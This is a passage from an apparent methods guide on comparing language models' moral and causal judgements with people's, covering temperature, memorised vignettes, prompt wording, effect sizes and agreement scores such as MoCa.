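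In *The Moral Turing Test*, Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2024) gave 60 dilemmas to 30 people and took 30 runs from each of two early versions of GPT-3.5. They set the temperature to 0.7 so that the models' answers would vary roughly as people's do. People accepted impersonal sacrifices, such as diverting a runaway boxcar, more readily than personal ones, such as pushing someone off a bridge. The standardised effect, which is the difference divided by the spread of the answers, was 0.69 for people, 2.23 for one model and 12.11 for the other, a size almost unknown in psychology. The models' larger effects could reflect a stronger reaction to the personal stories, nearly identical runs, or both.

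Adjusting the temperature to match the human spread is also risky, because a tester who keeps adjusting until the gap matches people's will find a match whether or not the model judges as they do. It is better to use the setting that the model's users would get, add a second one as a check, and report token probabilities where possible. Some developers fix the temperature or forbid zero for reasoning models. Answers are not always identical at zero, either. Across Madur's ten combinations of model and mode, some at temperature zero, the verdict varied between three runs on up to 7 of the 100 scenarios.

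### Stories the model has already read

Developers train language models on internet text that contains many copies of the famous vignettes. Papers, textbooks, encyclopaedia entries and lecture notes reprint the chairman's story, usually with Knobe's percentages. A model can learn the story's wording, the result, and the general lesson that people see bad side effects as intentional. Any of these could let it give human-like answers without judging the story it is given.

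Sometimes there is obvious evidence that a model has seen a story before, as when it mentions Knobe in its explanation. A tester can also give a model the first half of a story and see whether it completes the rest word for word. If it does, it has memorised the text, but a model that fails this test may still remember the study's result.

The simplest precaution is to change the names and setting, for example by turning the chairman into a head gardener and the environment into a neighbour's pond. This keeps the model from relying on remembered wording, but the tester must make sure that nothing relevant has changed. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) requires this of any edit meant to be irrelevant, since otherwise a changed answer could be a correct response to a changed case. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva had two people check 100 of their edited posts, and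 both judged that all of them kept the central conflict. Changing a trivial detail, adding one or removing a sentence altered 7.5% of verdicts, no more than asking the same question twice did. But retelling the post from another point of view altered 24.3%, although the events were the same, so a vignette in the third person should stay in the third person.

Software can compare the meaning of two texts more cheaply than people can. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) used it to check rewritten scenarios, whose similarity to their originals averaged 0.90, compared with 0.27 for random pairs. Such a score is useful for catching a rewrite that changes the subject, but much less useful for catching a small change that reverses the moral point, such as "shave" for "shame", so someone still has to read the stories.

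New stories with the same structure are a stronger test. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026) tested whether 41 models could follow a character's false beliefs. It used stories that researchers had written from scratch for a 2023 study to avoid this problem. The original study had tested a single model, which its developer has since withdrawn. But by 2026 the stories had been public for some time. A tester who wants to repeat an experiment on later models should keep some stories unpublished.

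Even with new stories, a model could still be applying a general lesson it knows to anything that resembles the chairman's case. To check for this, a tester needs stories where the familiar lesson gives the wrong answer. One example for causation is the motion-detector story in which one person is enough to set off the alarm.

Small edits that reverse the right answer are the most revealing, because the story still looks like the famous one. In the pen story, only the rule needs to change, so that professors may take pens and assistants are told to buy their own. A model that repeats the published result will name the professor, but the right answer is now the assistant. In the chairman's story, the vice-president can say that the program will *not* harm the environment. If it does so anyway, people should call the harm unintentional. Schröder and colleagues describe an earlier case, in which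 models seemed to understand false beliefs until researchers made the containers in the stories transparent. A character who can see the contents has no false belief, but the models still answered as if the character had one.

### Thirty scenarios and their rewordings

The change from "shame" to "shave" comes from an experiment by Schröder and colleagues, the fullest test of such edits on moral judgements. In 2023, Dillion and colleagues had found that GPT-3.5's ratings of a set of scenarios closely matched people's. Schröder and colleagues suspected that these scenarios were too similar to the model's training text, so they took 30 of them and reworded each one to change its meaning.

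The study included 374 American participants, after excluding people who failed an attention check. Each participant rated either the original or the reworded scenarios from −4 (extremely unethical) to 4 (extremely ethical). GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 70B and Centaur (a fine-tuned version of that Llama model) also rated each scenario ten times. People and models got the same instructions, including a warning that odd words were not errors. The models also saw some examples with ratings, as in the 2023 study.

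| | Correlation with people, original | Correlation with people, reworded | Average change in rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | | | 2.20 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.97 | 0.46 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.99 | 0.53 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.99 | 0.64 | 1.18 |
| Centaur | 0.99 | 0.61 | 1.25 |

On the original scenarios, every model's ratings matched people's almost perfectly. On the reworded ones, the correlations fell by a third or more, and the models' ratings changed much less than people's. GPT-4o-mini's ratings of the reworded scenarios correlated with people's at 0.53. Its ratings of the original scenarios matched people's ratings of the reworded ones almost as well, with a correlation of 0.52.

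Four of the changes show what went wrong.

| Scenario and change | People | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Finds an expensive briefcase and looks for its owner → its key | 3.36 → −0.47 | 3.64 → 3.74 |
| Campaigns to release wrongfully → rightfully convicted prisoners | 2.60 → −1.35 | 3.86 → 3.81 |
| Pays off debts before buying things for themselves → food for their children | 2.56 → −0.32 | 3.70 → 3.81 |
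| Sets traps to kill stray cats → rats | −2.78 → 1.24 | −3.96 → −1.59 |

The model's rating of the traps moved a long way in the right direction but stayed on the unethical side, while its ratings of the other three remained approving despite the change.

Schröder and colleagues conclude that models generalise from similar wording rather than similar meaning, and that they do not simulate human psychology. The evidence is clearest for the two GPT models. Llama and Centaur responded more to the rewordings, and the correlations between their original and reworded ratings (0.80 and 0.83) did not differ significantly from people's (0.54) after correction for multiple tests. But a separate analysis showed that their ratings changed in a different pattern from people's. Fine-tuning on human responses made Centaur barely more human-like here than the model it came from.

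The fall in the correlations slightly overstates the models' failure. The original scenarios were easy to sort into good and bad, but many of the rewordings moved people's average ratings towards the middle of the scale, where a high correlation is harder to reach. People also disagreed more about some bizarre rewordings, such as blocking one's wife from leaving earth or interacting with aliens. Neither problem explains why GPT-4o-mini gives a favourable rating to someone who finds a briefcase and tries to open it.

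The ratings can't show whether the model overlooked the new word or noticed it and gave it no weight. A tester could find out by asking the model, in a separate session, what the person was looking for. These models date from 2023 and 2024, and no one seems to have published a replication with newer ones. Models have since become much better at reading closely, so the figures are better evidence that the method is useful than of how current models perform.

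### One dilemma, four prompts

Rewording the question can matter as much as rewording the story. In 2025, Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl reported that o1-mini, an OpenAI model that reasons before answering, gave "decisively more utilitarian" answers than GPT-4o, which doesn't. A utilitarian answer saves the most people. The researchers gave both models the trolley problem, where pulling a lever diverts a trolley from five people to one, and the footbridge dilemma, where the only way to stop the trolley is to push someone into its path.

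Himmelreich (2026), in *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, repeated the study with GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and two later reasoning models, o3-mini and o3. The original prompt was "You know the Trolley Problem. Should I pull the lever?", followed by a request for "Yes or No" and the number of deaths. Over 1,000 runs per model, the reasoning models again answered "yes" more often than GPT-4o. Himmelreich then tried three other prompts, with 100 runs each. One swapped the order to "No or Yes", one described the dilemma instead of naming it, and one asked whether pulling the lever was morally permissible. The table gives the percentage of "yes" answers to the trolley problem.

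| Model | Original | Reversed order | Described | "Permissible" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14 | 14 | 100 | 99 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100 | 88 | 100 | 100 |
| o3-mini (reasoning) | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| o3 (reasoning) | 86 | 94 | 94 | 97 |

GPT-4o said "yes" to pulling the lever in 14% of runs and "no" in 17%. In the other 69% it refused or gave no clear answer, so the low "yes" rate does not reflect a judgment that pulling the lever is wrong. Leaving those runs out would have raised the rate to 45%, but that describes the model no better, because it says "yes" every time when someone explains the dilemma. GPT-4o-mini, which Pfeffer and colleagues had not tested, said "yes" to the original prompt in every run without reasoning. So the supposed effect of reasoning disappears on the trolley problem.

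Himmelreich attributes the refusals to the words "Should I", which can sound like a request for advice about killing someone. This can only be part of the explanation, because GPT-4o said "yes" in every run of the version that kept those words but replaced the opening sentence with a description of the dilemma. Changing either "Should I" or the opening sentence was enough to end the refusals, so they seem to have come from the combination of a request for advice and a famous name.

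The original finding partly holds for the footbridge dilemma. GPT-4o never answered that one should push the person, whatever the prompt. On the original prompt, o3-mini answered "yes" in 2% of runs and o3 in 5%, and both mostly refused. When the prompt described the dilemma, those figures rose to 71% and 43%. GPT-4o-mini, without reasoning, had the highest figure, answering that pushing was permissible in 92% of runs on one prompt, though it answered "yes" in at most 7% on the others. Its answers are doubtful evidence, since it also answered "yes" to the trolley problem when the prompt swapped the meanings of "yes" and "no".

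"Should I push him?" and "Is it permissible to push him?" are different questions, though Himmelreich treats them as equivalent. Someone can think an act permissible without recommending it. Some of the variation in answers may therefore be reasonable, and testers comparing models with people should ask people both questions too. Swapping the order of "yes" and "no" is a purer test because it doesn't change the meaning.

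The study also found by accident that GPT-4o's "yes" rate on the original prompt dropped from 30% to 14% between 5 and 14 March 2026, although the model version and settings were the same. Himmelreich suspects a change in OpenAI's safety filters, which operate outside the model, but can't confirm it.

Given these results, he advises researchers to use several prompts, collect answers on more than one date, and record the identifier that OpenAI returns for the system behind each answer, which he had not done. They should also analyse refusals instead of excluding them, and should not mistake a safety response for a moral judgement. All four models are now old, but the advice does not depend on them. In a story experiment, following it means giving the model both versions of every pair under each prompt and reporting the gap for each prompt separately, because an average would misrepresent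 both results if the gap were large under one prompt and absent under another that people treat as the same.

### A checklist of failures

| Failure | Sign in the data |
|---|---|
| Refusals distort the comparison | The share of usable answers differs between the two versions of a pair |
| Token probabilities miss the real answer | The listed options have little probability in total, or the likeliest one differs from the written answer |
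| The model favours a word or a position | Its answers change when the options swap places, or it says "yes" to a question and to its opposite |
| The scale leaves no room for an effect | Nearly every run of both versions gives the same rating |
| One answer influences the next | Answers in a shared session differ from those in separate sessions |
| A persona produces a stereotype | Personas differ more than the groups of people they describe |
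| The result depends on one prompt | The gap shrinks or reverses under a wording that people treat as the same |
| The temperature sets the size of the effect | The gap grows as the temperature falls, while the token probabilities stay the same |
| Too many runs make a trivial gap significant | The p-value is tiny but the gap is a fraction of a point, or it vanishes when the tester averages by story |
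| The service changed during the study | The same prompt gives different answers on different days, by more than the noise floor |
| The model repeats a published result | The effect appears in the famous story but not in new ones with the same structure |
| The model overlooks an edit | Its rating stays the same, and it answers a question about the changed fact incorrectly |
| The model notices an edit but gives it no weight | Its rating stays the same, although it answers the question about the changed fact correctly |

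## Scoring a single experiment

When a model has answered both versions of a story, the simplest way to score the result is to subtract one average answer from the other. This is the raw effect. It is easy to interpret because it is in the units of the answer scale, so a raw effect of 0.5 means that the model's ratings rose by half a point. But half a point means more on a scale from 1 to 4 than on a scale from 1 to 10. To compare results across scales, psychologists divide the raw effect by the spread of the answers, which gives a standardised effect. The most common version is Cohen's d. For two groups of equal size,

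d = (M₁ − M₂) / s, where s = √((s₁² + s₂²) / 2)

M₁ and M₂ are the average answers to the two versions. The standard deviations, s₁ and s₂, measure how far the answers to each version typically lie from their average.

For people, d measures the effect of a change in the story relative to how much people ordinarily disagree. A model's answers vary only from run to run, often very little, and dividing by such a small s turns a modest raw effect into a very large d.

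### Blame for a car crash

*Road Rage Against the Machine* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 share people's tendency to blame machines more than humans for the same harm. In the first study, the models read a Chinese news report about a car whose driver shares control with an automated system. Either the driver or the system causes a crash that kills a pedestrian, depending on the version. The models then rated blame from 1 to 10. Chu and colleagues compared these ratings with the answers of 325 Chinese participants in an earlier experiment.

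On average, people gave the machine 7.92 for blame and the driver 7.42, while GPT-4 gave them 9.01 and 8.30. The raw effect was 0.50 for people and 0.71 for GPT-4, which is 1.4 times as large. The standardised effect was 0.27 for people and 0.99 for GPT-4, which is 3.7 times as large. Most of the apparent exaggeration arises because GPT-4's ratings varied less, with a spread of about 0.72 points compared with 1.85 for people. Dividing GPT-4's raw effect by people's spread gives 0.38, which is fairer to compare with people's 0.27 because both use the same unit.

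On how far the driver or the machine caused the death, GPT-4's d was twice people's, but its raw effect was smaller (0.41 compared with 0.68). The raw effect could not have been much larger, because GPT-4 already rated the driver at 9.32 out of 10.

The table gives the averages, with standard deviations in brackets, for the first study and a later one with a new story. The last column gives each raw effect divided by the standard deviation for people.

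| Story and question | Who answered | Machine | Human driver | Raw effect | d | On people's spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared control, blame | People | 7.92 (1.62) | 7.42 (2.05) | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| | GPT-4 | 9.01 (0.74) | 8.30 (0.69) | 0.71 | 0.99 | 0.38 |
| Shared control, cause | People | 7.90 (1.60) | 7.22 (2.14) | 0.68 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| | GPT-4 | 9.73 (0.47) | 9.32 (0.61) | 0.41 | 0.75 | 0.22 |
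| New crash, blame | People | 6.73 (2.65) | 5.24 (2.40) | 1.49 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| | GPT-4 | 6.72 (0.99) | 3.80 (0.91) | 2.92 | 3.05 | 1.16 |
| | GPT-3.5 | 6.38 (0.89) | 5.35 (0.66) | 1.03 | 1.31 | 0.41 |
| New crash, cause | People | 6.82 (2.43) | 6.08 (2.47) | 0.74 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| | GPT-4 | 7.89 (1.14) | 6.45 (1.39) | 1.44 | 1.13 | 0.59 |
| | GPT-3.5 | 6.78 (1.15) | 6.06 (1.28) | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.29 |

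In the first study, GPT-3.5 showed no significant difference between machine and driver on either question.

The two versions differ in more than whether a human or a machine is driving. One asks about a driver, while the other asks about "the automated driving system and its manufacturer", and people may blame a company more readily than a machine. It is still fair to compare people with models, since both answered the same questions, but it is less clear that either is biased against machines as such.

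Chu and colleagues' second study used four English stories from earlier research in which the driver is merely unlucky. A pedestrian or a dog runs in front of the car, or a tree falls. On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-4 rated the same action as 0.08 more harmful and 0.08 less morally right when the car was driverless. The American participants in the original research also tended to rate the driverless car's action as more harmful and less morally right. But they rated it as more intentional and held the car more responsible, whereas GPT-4 rated it as 0.08 less intentional and held the car less responsible in two of the four stories. The models' explanations were usually that driverless cars follow programs and have no intentions. Chu and colleagues did not have the original human data, so they could compare the direction of the effects but not their size.

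Any of these stories could have been in a model's training data, so Chu and colleagues wrote a new one for their third study. In one version, a supermarket's driver swerves when another vehicle suddenly changes lane, and the driver loses control and kills a pedestrian on the pavement. In the other version, the supermarket's vehicle is fully automated. In November 2023, the researchers collected ratings from 259 Chinese participants and from 234 sessions with each model.

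People and both models blamed the machine more than the driver. GPT-4's effect was five times as large as people's when measured by d, but its raw effect was only about twice as large. GPT-4 blamed the machine almost exactly as much as people did (6.72 and 6.73) but blamed the human driver much less (3.80 and 5.24), so its larger effect came from leniency towards an unlucky driver rather than harshness towards the machine. For causal responsibility, GPT-3.5's d of 0.59 was twice people's, but its raw effect of 0.72 nearly matched people's 0.74, so the larger d should not be read as exaggeration.

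Because the story was new, the models were unlikely to be repeating a published result. They could still have learned a general hostility to driverless cars from the many articles about their crashes. Chu and colleagues also doubt that people and models reached similar answers in the same way. Emotion had been one explanation for people's blame in the earlier experiment, but participants who read the new story reported no more negative feeling about the machine's crash than about the driver's.

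### When every run gives the same answer

If a model gives the same answer in every run of both versions, s is zero and d is undefined. Park, Schoenegger and Zhu (2023) ran into this problem in *Diminished Diversity-of-Thought in a Standard Large Language Model*, when they repeated 14 studies from *Many Labs 2* on a version of GPT-3.5, with about 1,000 runs per study at temperature 1. In six of the studies, at least 99% of the runs gave the same answer to a central question, so they could not do the planned analysis. They called this the "correct answer" effect, because the model answered questions about politics, taste and morality as uniformly as if each had a single correct answer. They acknowledge that the 99% threshold is arbitrary.

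A model can give the same answer in almost every run and still change it when the options are reordered. When the political options ran from liberal to conservative, 99.6% of runs chose "strongly conservative", but when the researchers reversed the order, 99.3% chose "strongly liberal". The model almost always picked the last option in both orders.

Knobe's chairman story was among the six studies. In every run, the chairman who harmed the environment received "a lot of blame", the top of a seven-point scale. In 99.2% of runs, the chairman who helped it received "a lot of praise", so average blame and average praise differed by only about 0.04 points. With the options reversed, 94% of runs still had the highest blame, but 96.3% had no praise, and the gap grew to about 5.4 points. Someone who saw only the original order could mistake the small spread in its answers for precision.

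Park and colleagues also checked whether the uniformity came from asking a single "person" repeatedly. They told the model to answer as people with random combinations of age, race, religion and education, and asked whether pushing someone is permissible in the footbridge dilemma. The model answered no in all 982 runs, whereas about 17% of the people in *Many Labs 2* had answered yes.

### Eight experiments on four models

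Almeida and colleagues looked for the same effect in later models by repeating eight experiments on GPT-4, Claude 2.1, Gemini Pro and Llama 2 Chat 70b, with 100 runs per model in most experiments. They chose high temperatures to increase variation. GPT-4 ran at 1.2 on a scale that went up to 2, while Gemini Pro ran at 0.95 and Claude and Llama at 0.85 on scales that went up to 1. A difference in spread between two models may therefore partly reflect their temperature settings.

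The researchers compared two hypotheses. The first is that models' answers closely match ordinary people's, in which case the same changes to a story should have significant effects of roughly the same size on both. The second is that models get from story to verdict by a different logic, in which case their answers should diverge from people's, especially in experiments designed to find out how people reach their verdicts.

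The models followed people's pattern on intentional action and mostly exaggerated it. In every run, GPT-4, Claude and Gemini said that the chairman harmed the environment intentionally in the harm version and did not help it intentionally in the help version. Llama also said "yes" more often in the harm version, with a Cramér's V of 0.39, where 0 means the version makes no difference to the answer and 1 means it fully determines it. Knobe's original percentages correspond to about 0.59, so Llama's effect was probably weaker than people's, although Almeida and colleagues describe the effect as stronger in all the models.

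The models rated blame and praise before answering the question about intention, and on average their ratings varied less than people's. Their average standard deviation was 0.30 for blame and 0.77 for praise, compared with 1.32 and 1.41 for people. Claude gave the helpful chairman a praise rating of 3 in every run, but Gemini's praise ratings varied more than people's. The standardised difference between blame and praise ranged from 1.58 to 11.06 across models.

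The causation experiment used stories by Icard and colleagues that vary whether Billy is allowed in a room with a motion detector. When it took two people to set off the detector, all four models rated Billy as more of a cause if he was breaking the rule, as people do, though Claude's effect was small and uncertain. When one person is enough, people rate a rule-breaker as less of a cause, but GPT-4 and Gemini still rated Billy as more of one (d = 1.2 and 0.71). We would expect this from a model that associates rule-breaking with causing trouble. GPT-4's effect was smaller than in the two-person case, however, so the number of people needed did affect its ratings somewhat.

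Claude's and Llama's ratings fell in the sample, as people's did (d = −0.48 and −0.33). Almeida and colleagues count this as the human pattern, but both confidence intervals include zero. Each model had only 100 runs across 16 conditions, or about six per condition, so the evidence that its ratings fell is weak.

A single correlation can mislead, as the average ratings in those 16 conditions show. GPT-4's ratings had the highest correlation with people's of the four models, at 0.68, even though they moved in the wrong direction when one person was enough. Claude's ratings moved in the right direction in both structures, but their correlation with people's was −0.01.

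GPT-4's difficulty fits a wider pattern. Icard and colleagues found an interaction, meaning that the effect of breaking a rule depends on the causal structure. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) cites work by Cui and colleagues in which GPT-4 reproduced 73–81% of simple effects from dozens of psychology experiments but only 46–63% of interactions. An experiment that changes only one feature is therefore an easier test than it may appear.

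In the deception experiment, GPT-4 gave a usable answer every time and Gemini did so in 67% of runs. Claude and Llama mostly wrote long replies instead of choosing an option. Almeida and colleagues scored "forbidden" as 0, "permissible" as 1 and "obligatory" as 2, and averaged the scores for each of the nine stories. GPT-4's averages correlated with people's at 0.96, and Gemini's at 0.82. GPT-4 gave the same answer in every run for six of the nine stories, and its average standard deviation was 0.16, compared with 0.53 for people. It was less likely than people to call deception obligatory where telling the truth would kill someone, which the researchers suggest may reflect deliberate steering by OpenAI.

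The other five experiments gave mixed results:

- On a questionnaire about which considerations matter to right and wrong, all four models gave loyalty less weight than people did.
- When judging whether someone had broken a rule, models and people both gave the rule's purpose more weight if that purpose was morally good.
- When each reader learned of only one outcome, three of the models let a bad outcome affect their ratings of probability, negligence and blame far more than people did (d of 1.43 to 5.97, compared with at most 0.83).
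- When readers saw both outcomes, the effect on probability and negligence shrank for people, disappeared for GPT-4 and Gemini, stayed mostly large for Claude and mostly grew for Llama.
- On consent, people thought that a capable person who had not thought a decision through could still consent validly, while the models rated such consent as less valid than a considered decision.

Neither hypothesis fits all of these results. The changes that affected people usually affected the models too, but the effects differed in size and sometimes in direction. Almeida and colleagues (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2024) conclude that models tend to exaggerate human effects, partly because their answers vary less, which automatically raises the study's measures of effect size. The models' answers varied less on average in most of the experiments. The clearest exception was the rule-breaking experiment,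 with an average standard deviation of 1.36 for models and 1.58 for people.

With ratings, a tester can find out how much of the exaggeration comes from spread by dividing the model's raw effect by people's spread, as in the crash example. This isn't possible with yes/no answers, because the percentage of "yes" answers determines the spread. If a share p of the answers are "yes", the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), which is 0.5 when answers split evenly and 0 when they all agree. GPT-4's answers to the chairman story, 100% and 0% "yes", have no spread, but the raw gap of 100 percentage points is also much larger than Knobe's 59. For yes/no questions, the tester should just report the percentages.

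Familiarity with the stories can't fully explain why the models' answers varied less than people's. The chairman story is famous, but the same pattern appeared in the deception experiment, which was still in an unpublished manuscript, and in the hindsight experiments, which had been published only in 2023.

### Results from newer models

Newer models have long since replaced all four of these, as well as the models in Chu and colleagues' 2026 study, which used answers from 2023. Nobody seems to have repeated all eight experiments on models from 2025 or 2026, although other researchers have rerun the chairman story.

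Saynova, Hansson and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models*, gave GPT-4o and three small open models the same 14 studies that Park and colleagues had used. For the chairman story, GPT-4o's d was 15.12 at temperature 0.1, 21.55 at 0.5 and 10.39 at 1, compared with 1.75 for people in *Many Labs 2*. By this measure, GPT-4o's effect was between 6 and 12 times as large as people's, depending on the temperature, which is unrelated to the content of the story. Mistral 7B's effect fell from 6.36 at temperature 0.1 to 3.04 at 1. GPT-4o clearly distinguished harm from help in the same direction as people, but these values of d do not show by how much.

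Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *HumanStudy-Bench*, tested ten more recent models on 12 classic studies, including Knobe's. The models included Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT 5 Nano, which are among the smaller and cheaper models from their developers. The researchers scored two things separately: whether people and models supported the same conclusion about an effect, and whether the effect was the same size. For a single test, the basic form of the first score is

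A = π_h·π_a + (1 − π_h)(1 − π_a)

where π_h is the probability that the effect exists given the human data, and π_a is the same probability given the model's data. If the human evidence is nearly conclusive (0.99) and the model's is weak (0.20), A is about 0.21. If the human evidence is evenly balanced, A is 0.5 whatever the model does, so the model neither gains nor loses much from a noisy study. The full version also marks a model down for producing an effect in the opposite direction.

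No model did well on both scores. Gemini 3 Flash had the highest score for conclusions, 0.53 out of 1, when the researchers gave it the participants' demographic details, but it scored only 0.14 for effect sizes. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the highest score for effect sizes, 0.27, compared with about 0.93 for an ideal human replication. The models' effects were more scattered than people's and often more extreme, but the main problem was that the largest effects in people were mostly not the largest in the models. These scores cover all 12 studies, so they don't measure how closely any model matched people on the chairman story.

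The mismatch in the ordering also weakens a common proposal for working around exaggeration, which is to use simulated participants only to rank effects, for example to find the most promising of several interventions. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) describes this proposal and warns that the rankings will be coarser than they look, and the evidence from Liu and colleagues suggests they could be very coarse.

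### What to report

Many studies report only whether the model's effect was statistically significant. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) repeated nine laboratory experiments from operations management on 11 models. It counted an experiment as replicated when the hypothesis test gave the same result as the original at the 0.01 level. By this standard, the largest Qwen 2.5 model replicated seven of the nine. But GPT-4's effect on the new crash story would still pass such a test if it were half or twice the size. A tester should at least report the average and standard deviation for each version, separately for people and for the model. Readers can calculate any of the effect sizes in the crash table from these eight numbers.

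The tester should also test the interaction between group and condition, which asks whether the change in the story affected the model more than it affected people. On a rating scale, it is one raw effect minus the other:

interaction = (M₁ − M₂ for the model) − (M₁ − M₂ for people)

For blame in the shared-control crash, the interaction is 0.71 − 0.50 = 0.21 points. The published averages, spreads and sample sizes give a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.24 to 0.66. This includes zero, so the data don't show that GPT-4 had a larger effect than people, even though its d was 3.7 times as large. For the new crash, the interaction is 1.43 points, with an interval of roughly 0.77 to 2.09, so GPT-4's effect was larger than people's for that story and prompt. Comparing p-values would not have revealed this difference between the stories, because GPT-4's effect on blame was highly significant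 in both.

An interaction close to zero does not show that the model matches people. The interval for the shared-control crash is wide enough to include a GPT-4 effect half as large as people's, or twice as large. To claim a match, the tester has to decide beforehand on the largest difference that counts as negligible, then show that the whole interval lies within that margin.

Even this test can be too easy to pass when the human effect is small. *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?* (2026) used Claude Sonnet 5.5 to simulate people's responses to a message about social norms. On three of four targets, the simulated effect on intentions was within 0.10 of the human effect. Always predicting no effect would have passed on all four. The researchers added this check after seeing their results, but it depends only on the human data, so other testers can run it before they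 query a model. If a prediction of no effect would pass, the experiment needs a narrower margin or a story with a larger human effect.

The last thing to publish is the full distribution of answers for each version, meaning the share at each point of the scale. Averages and standard deviations can be similar even when the distributions are very different. In the experiment by Park and colleagues, with the options reversed, GPT-3.5's ratings of the harmful chairman's blame averaged about 6.6, with a standard deviation of about 1.4. People's ratings in *Many Labs 2* averaged about 6.0, with a standard deviation of about 1.2. But only half of the people chose the highest rating, and most of the others chose 4, 5 or 6. The model chose the highest rating in 94% of runs and the lowest in 6%, and almost never anything in between.

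## Scoring agreement over many stories

A model can match people on one famous story and disagree with them on most others, so researchers give a model a large collection of stories and calculate a single agreement score. For *MoCa*, Nie and colleagues assembled 144 stories about causation from 20 papers and 62 about moral permissibility from another four. In one causal story, a merry-go-round horse can carry only one child. Suzy is already on it when Billy climbs on against the rules, and the horse breaks. The question is whether Billy caused it to break. In one moral story, a teenager is about to set off a bomb that will kill him and everyone else in the building, and the question is whether it is permissible to kill him first.

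For the causation set, the researchers looked for pairs of stories where a small change had significantly altered people's judgements, whereas for the morality set they took every story in the four papers. They then collected 25 new yes/no answers to each story from British and American participants, and experts marked which features each story contained, such as a broken norm.

### The three-way score

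A story counts as a "yes" if more than 60% of people said yes, a "no" if fewer than 40% did, and "ambiguous" in between. When Nie and colleagues could read a model's token probabilities, they applied the same cut-offs to its probability of "yes". They took only one written answer per story from chat models, because repeated sampling on a few stories had always produced the same answer. Chat models could also reply "not sure", which counted as ambiguous. The score is the percentage of stories on which the model's label matches people's.

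All the models in the study date from 2023 or earlier. GPT-4 scored highest on both sets, with 43.1% on causation and 41.9% on morality. The table compares these scores with what a model could get by giving the same answer every time. The last row is for a model that matches every clear majority but never answers "ambiguous".

| Answers | Causal stories | Moral stories |
|---|---|---|
| Always "yes" | 33.3% | 37.1% |
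| Always "no" | 34.7% | 16.1% |
| Always "ambiguous" | 31.9% | 46.8% |
| GPT-4 | 43.1% | 41.9% |
| Right on every clear story, never "ambiguous" | 68.1% | 53.2% |

GPT-4 scored about eight percentage points higher on causation than a model that always answers "no". A chat model that replied "not sure" to every morality question would have scored higher than every model in the study, including GPT-4.

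The last row shows why the score is hard to interpret. A model that always gives a definite answer is marked wrong on almost a third of the causal stories and almost half of the moral ones, however well it judges the rest. GPT-4's low scores could therefore mean that it contradicted clear majorities or that it gave definite answers where people were split. Testers should publish a three-by-three table of people's labels against the model's to show how often each happened.

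The margins of error also look too small. Nie and colleagues give GPT-4's causal score as 43.1% plus or minus 5.9 points. Another model they tested scored 41.3%, which is impossible with 144 stories, since 59 matches make 41.0% and 60 make 41.7%. It is possible with 288 items, and the width of the intervals also fits 288, so the analysis seems to have counted each story twice. This doesn't affect the percentages in the table, but with 144 separate stories GPT-4's margin would be about eight points, putting its score between 35% and 51%. A model that always answered "no" would score almost exactly the lower figure. Stories from the same paper also resemble each other, so a tester calculating the interval should resample whole papers.

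### How well people would score

The human labels are uncertain as well. With 25 answers, the standard error of the share who say yes is

√(p(1 − p) / 25)

where p is the share in the whole population. For an evenly divided population, this is 0.1, as large as the distance from 50% to either cut-off. Such a story gets the label "ambiguous" only 77% of the time. Otherwise it becomes a "yes" or a "no" by luck, and a model that correctly treats it as ambiguous loses the point. If 65% of the population would say yes, the label is wrongly "ambiguous" 37% of the time.

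Even a perfect model would therefore score less than 100%. The best score it could expect is called the noise ceiling, and a tester can start to estimate it by comparing people with people:

1. For each story, drop one of the 25 answers at random and divide the other 24 into two groups of 12.
2. Label the story separately for each group, using the same cut-offs.
3. Count the percentage of stories on which the two labels match.
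4. Repeat this for a thousand random divisions and take the average.

Dropping an answer keeps the groups the same size, which matters because the cut-offs can give different results for groups of different sizes. An evenly divided population gets the label "ambiguous" 61% of the time with 12 answers but 42% with 13.

The result will be lower than the true ceiling because a label from 12 people is noisier than one from 25. When the population is evenly divided on a story, two groups of 12 get the same label 45% of the time, and two groups of 25 do 62% of the time. A model that correctly predicted this even split would match the label from one group of 25 in 77% of cases.

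For correlations, a standard formula corrects for group size. If the two halves' shares of "yes" correlate at r across stories, two full groups should correlate at about

2r / (1 + r)

and a perfect model should correlate with one full group at about the square root of that. If r is 0.80, these figures are 0.89 and 0.94. The three-way score has no equally simple correction, so the tester would have to simulate groups of 25 or recruit another 25 people per story. Nie and colleagues don't report a ceiling for their set, but they released the individual answers, so others can estimate one.

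### Three other measures

Nie and colleagues also report three measures that don't depend on sorting the model's answers into three labels. The area under the curve (AUC) uses only the stories with a clear majority. It is the chance that a model gives a higher probability of "yes" to a randomly chosen "yes" story than to a randomly chosen "no" story, so guessing scores 0.5. AUC depends only on how the model ranks the stories, so a model whose "yes" probabilities are too high overall isn't penalized as long as they are higher still for the stories where most people answered "yes".

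Mean absolute error is the average gap between the model's probability of "yes" and the share of people who said yes. It rewards being close, and a cautious model that stays near 50% is never far wrong. Cross-entropy punishes confident mistakes much more heavily. For each story it is

−[h ln p + (1 − h) ln(1 − p)]

where h is the share of people who said yes and p is the model's probability. If p is 0.5 for every story, cross-entropy is 0.69 whatever people said. If p is 0 or 1 and even one person disagreed, it is infinite, so the tester has to set a limit on p. A chat model's written answer counts as a probability of 1, so its cross-entropy depends heavily on that limit.

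The table shows how four models did on the causal stories. Davinci-002 and davinci-003 are two versions of GPT-3.5, and Alpaca-7B is a small open model. Lower scores are better in the last two columns.

| Model | Three-way score | AUC | Mean absolute error | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | 32.3% | 0.51 | 0.28 | 0.65 |
| Davinci-002 | 37.8% | 0.61 | 0.31 | 0.72 |
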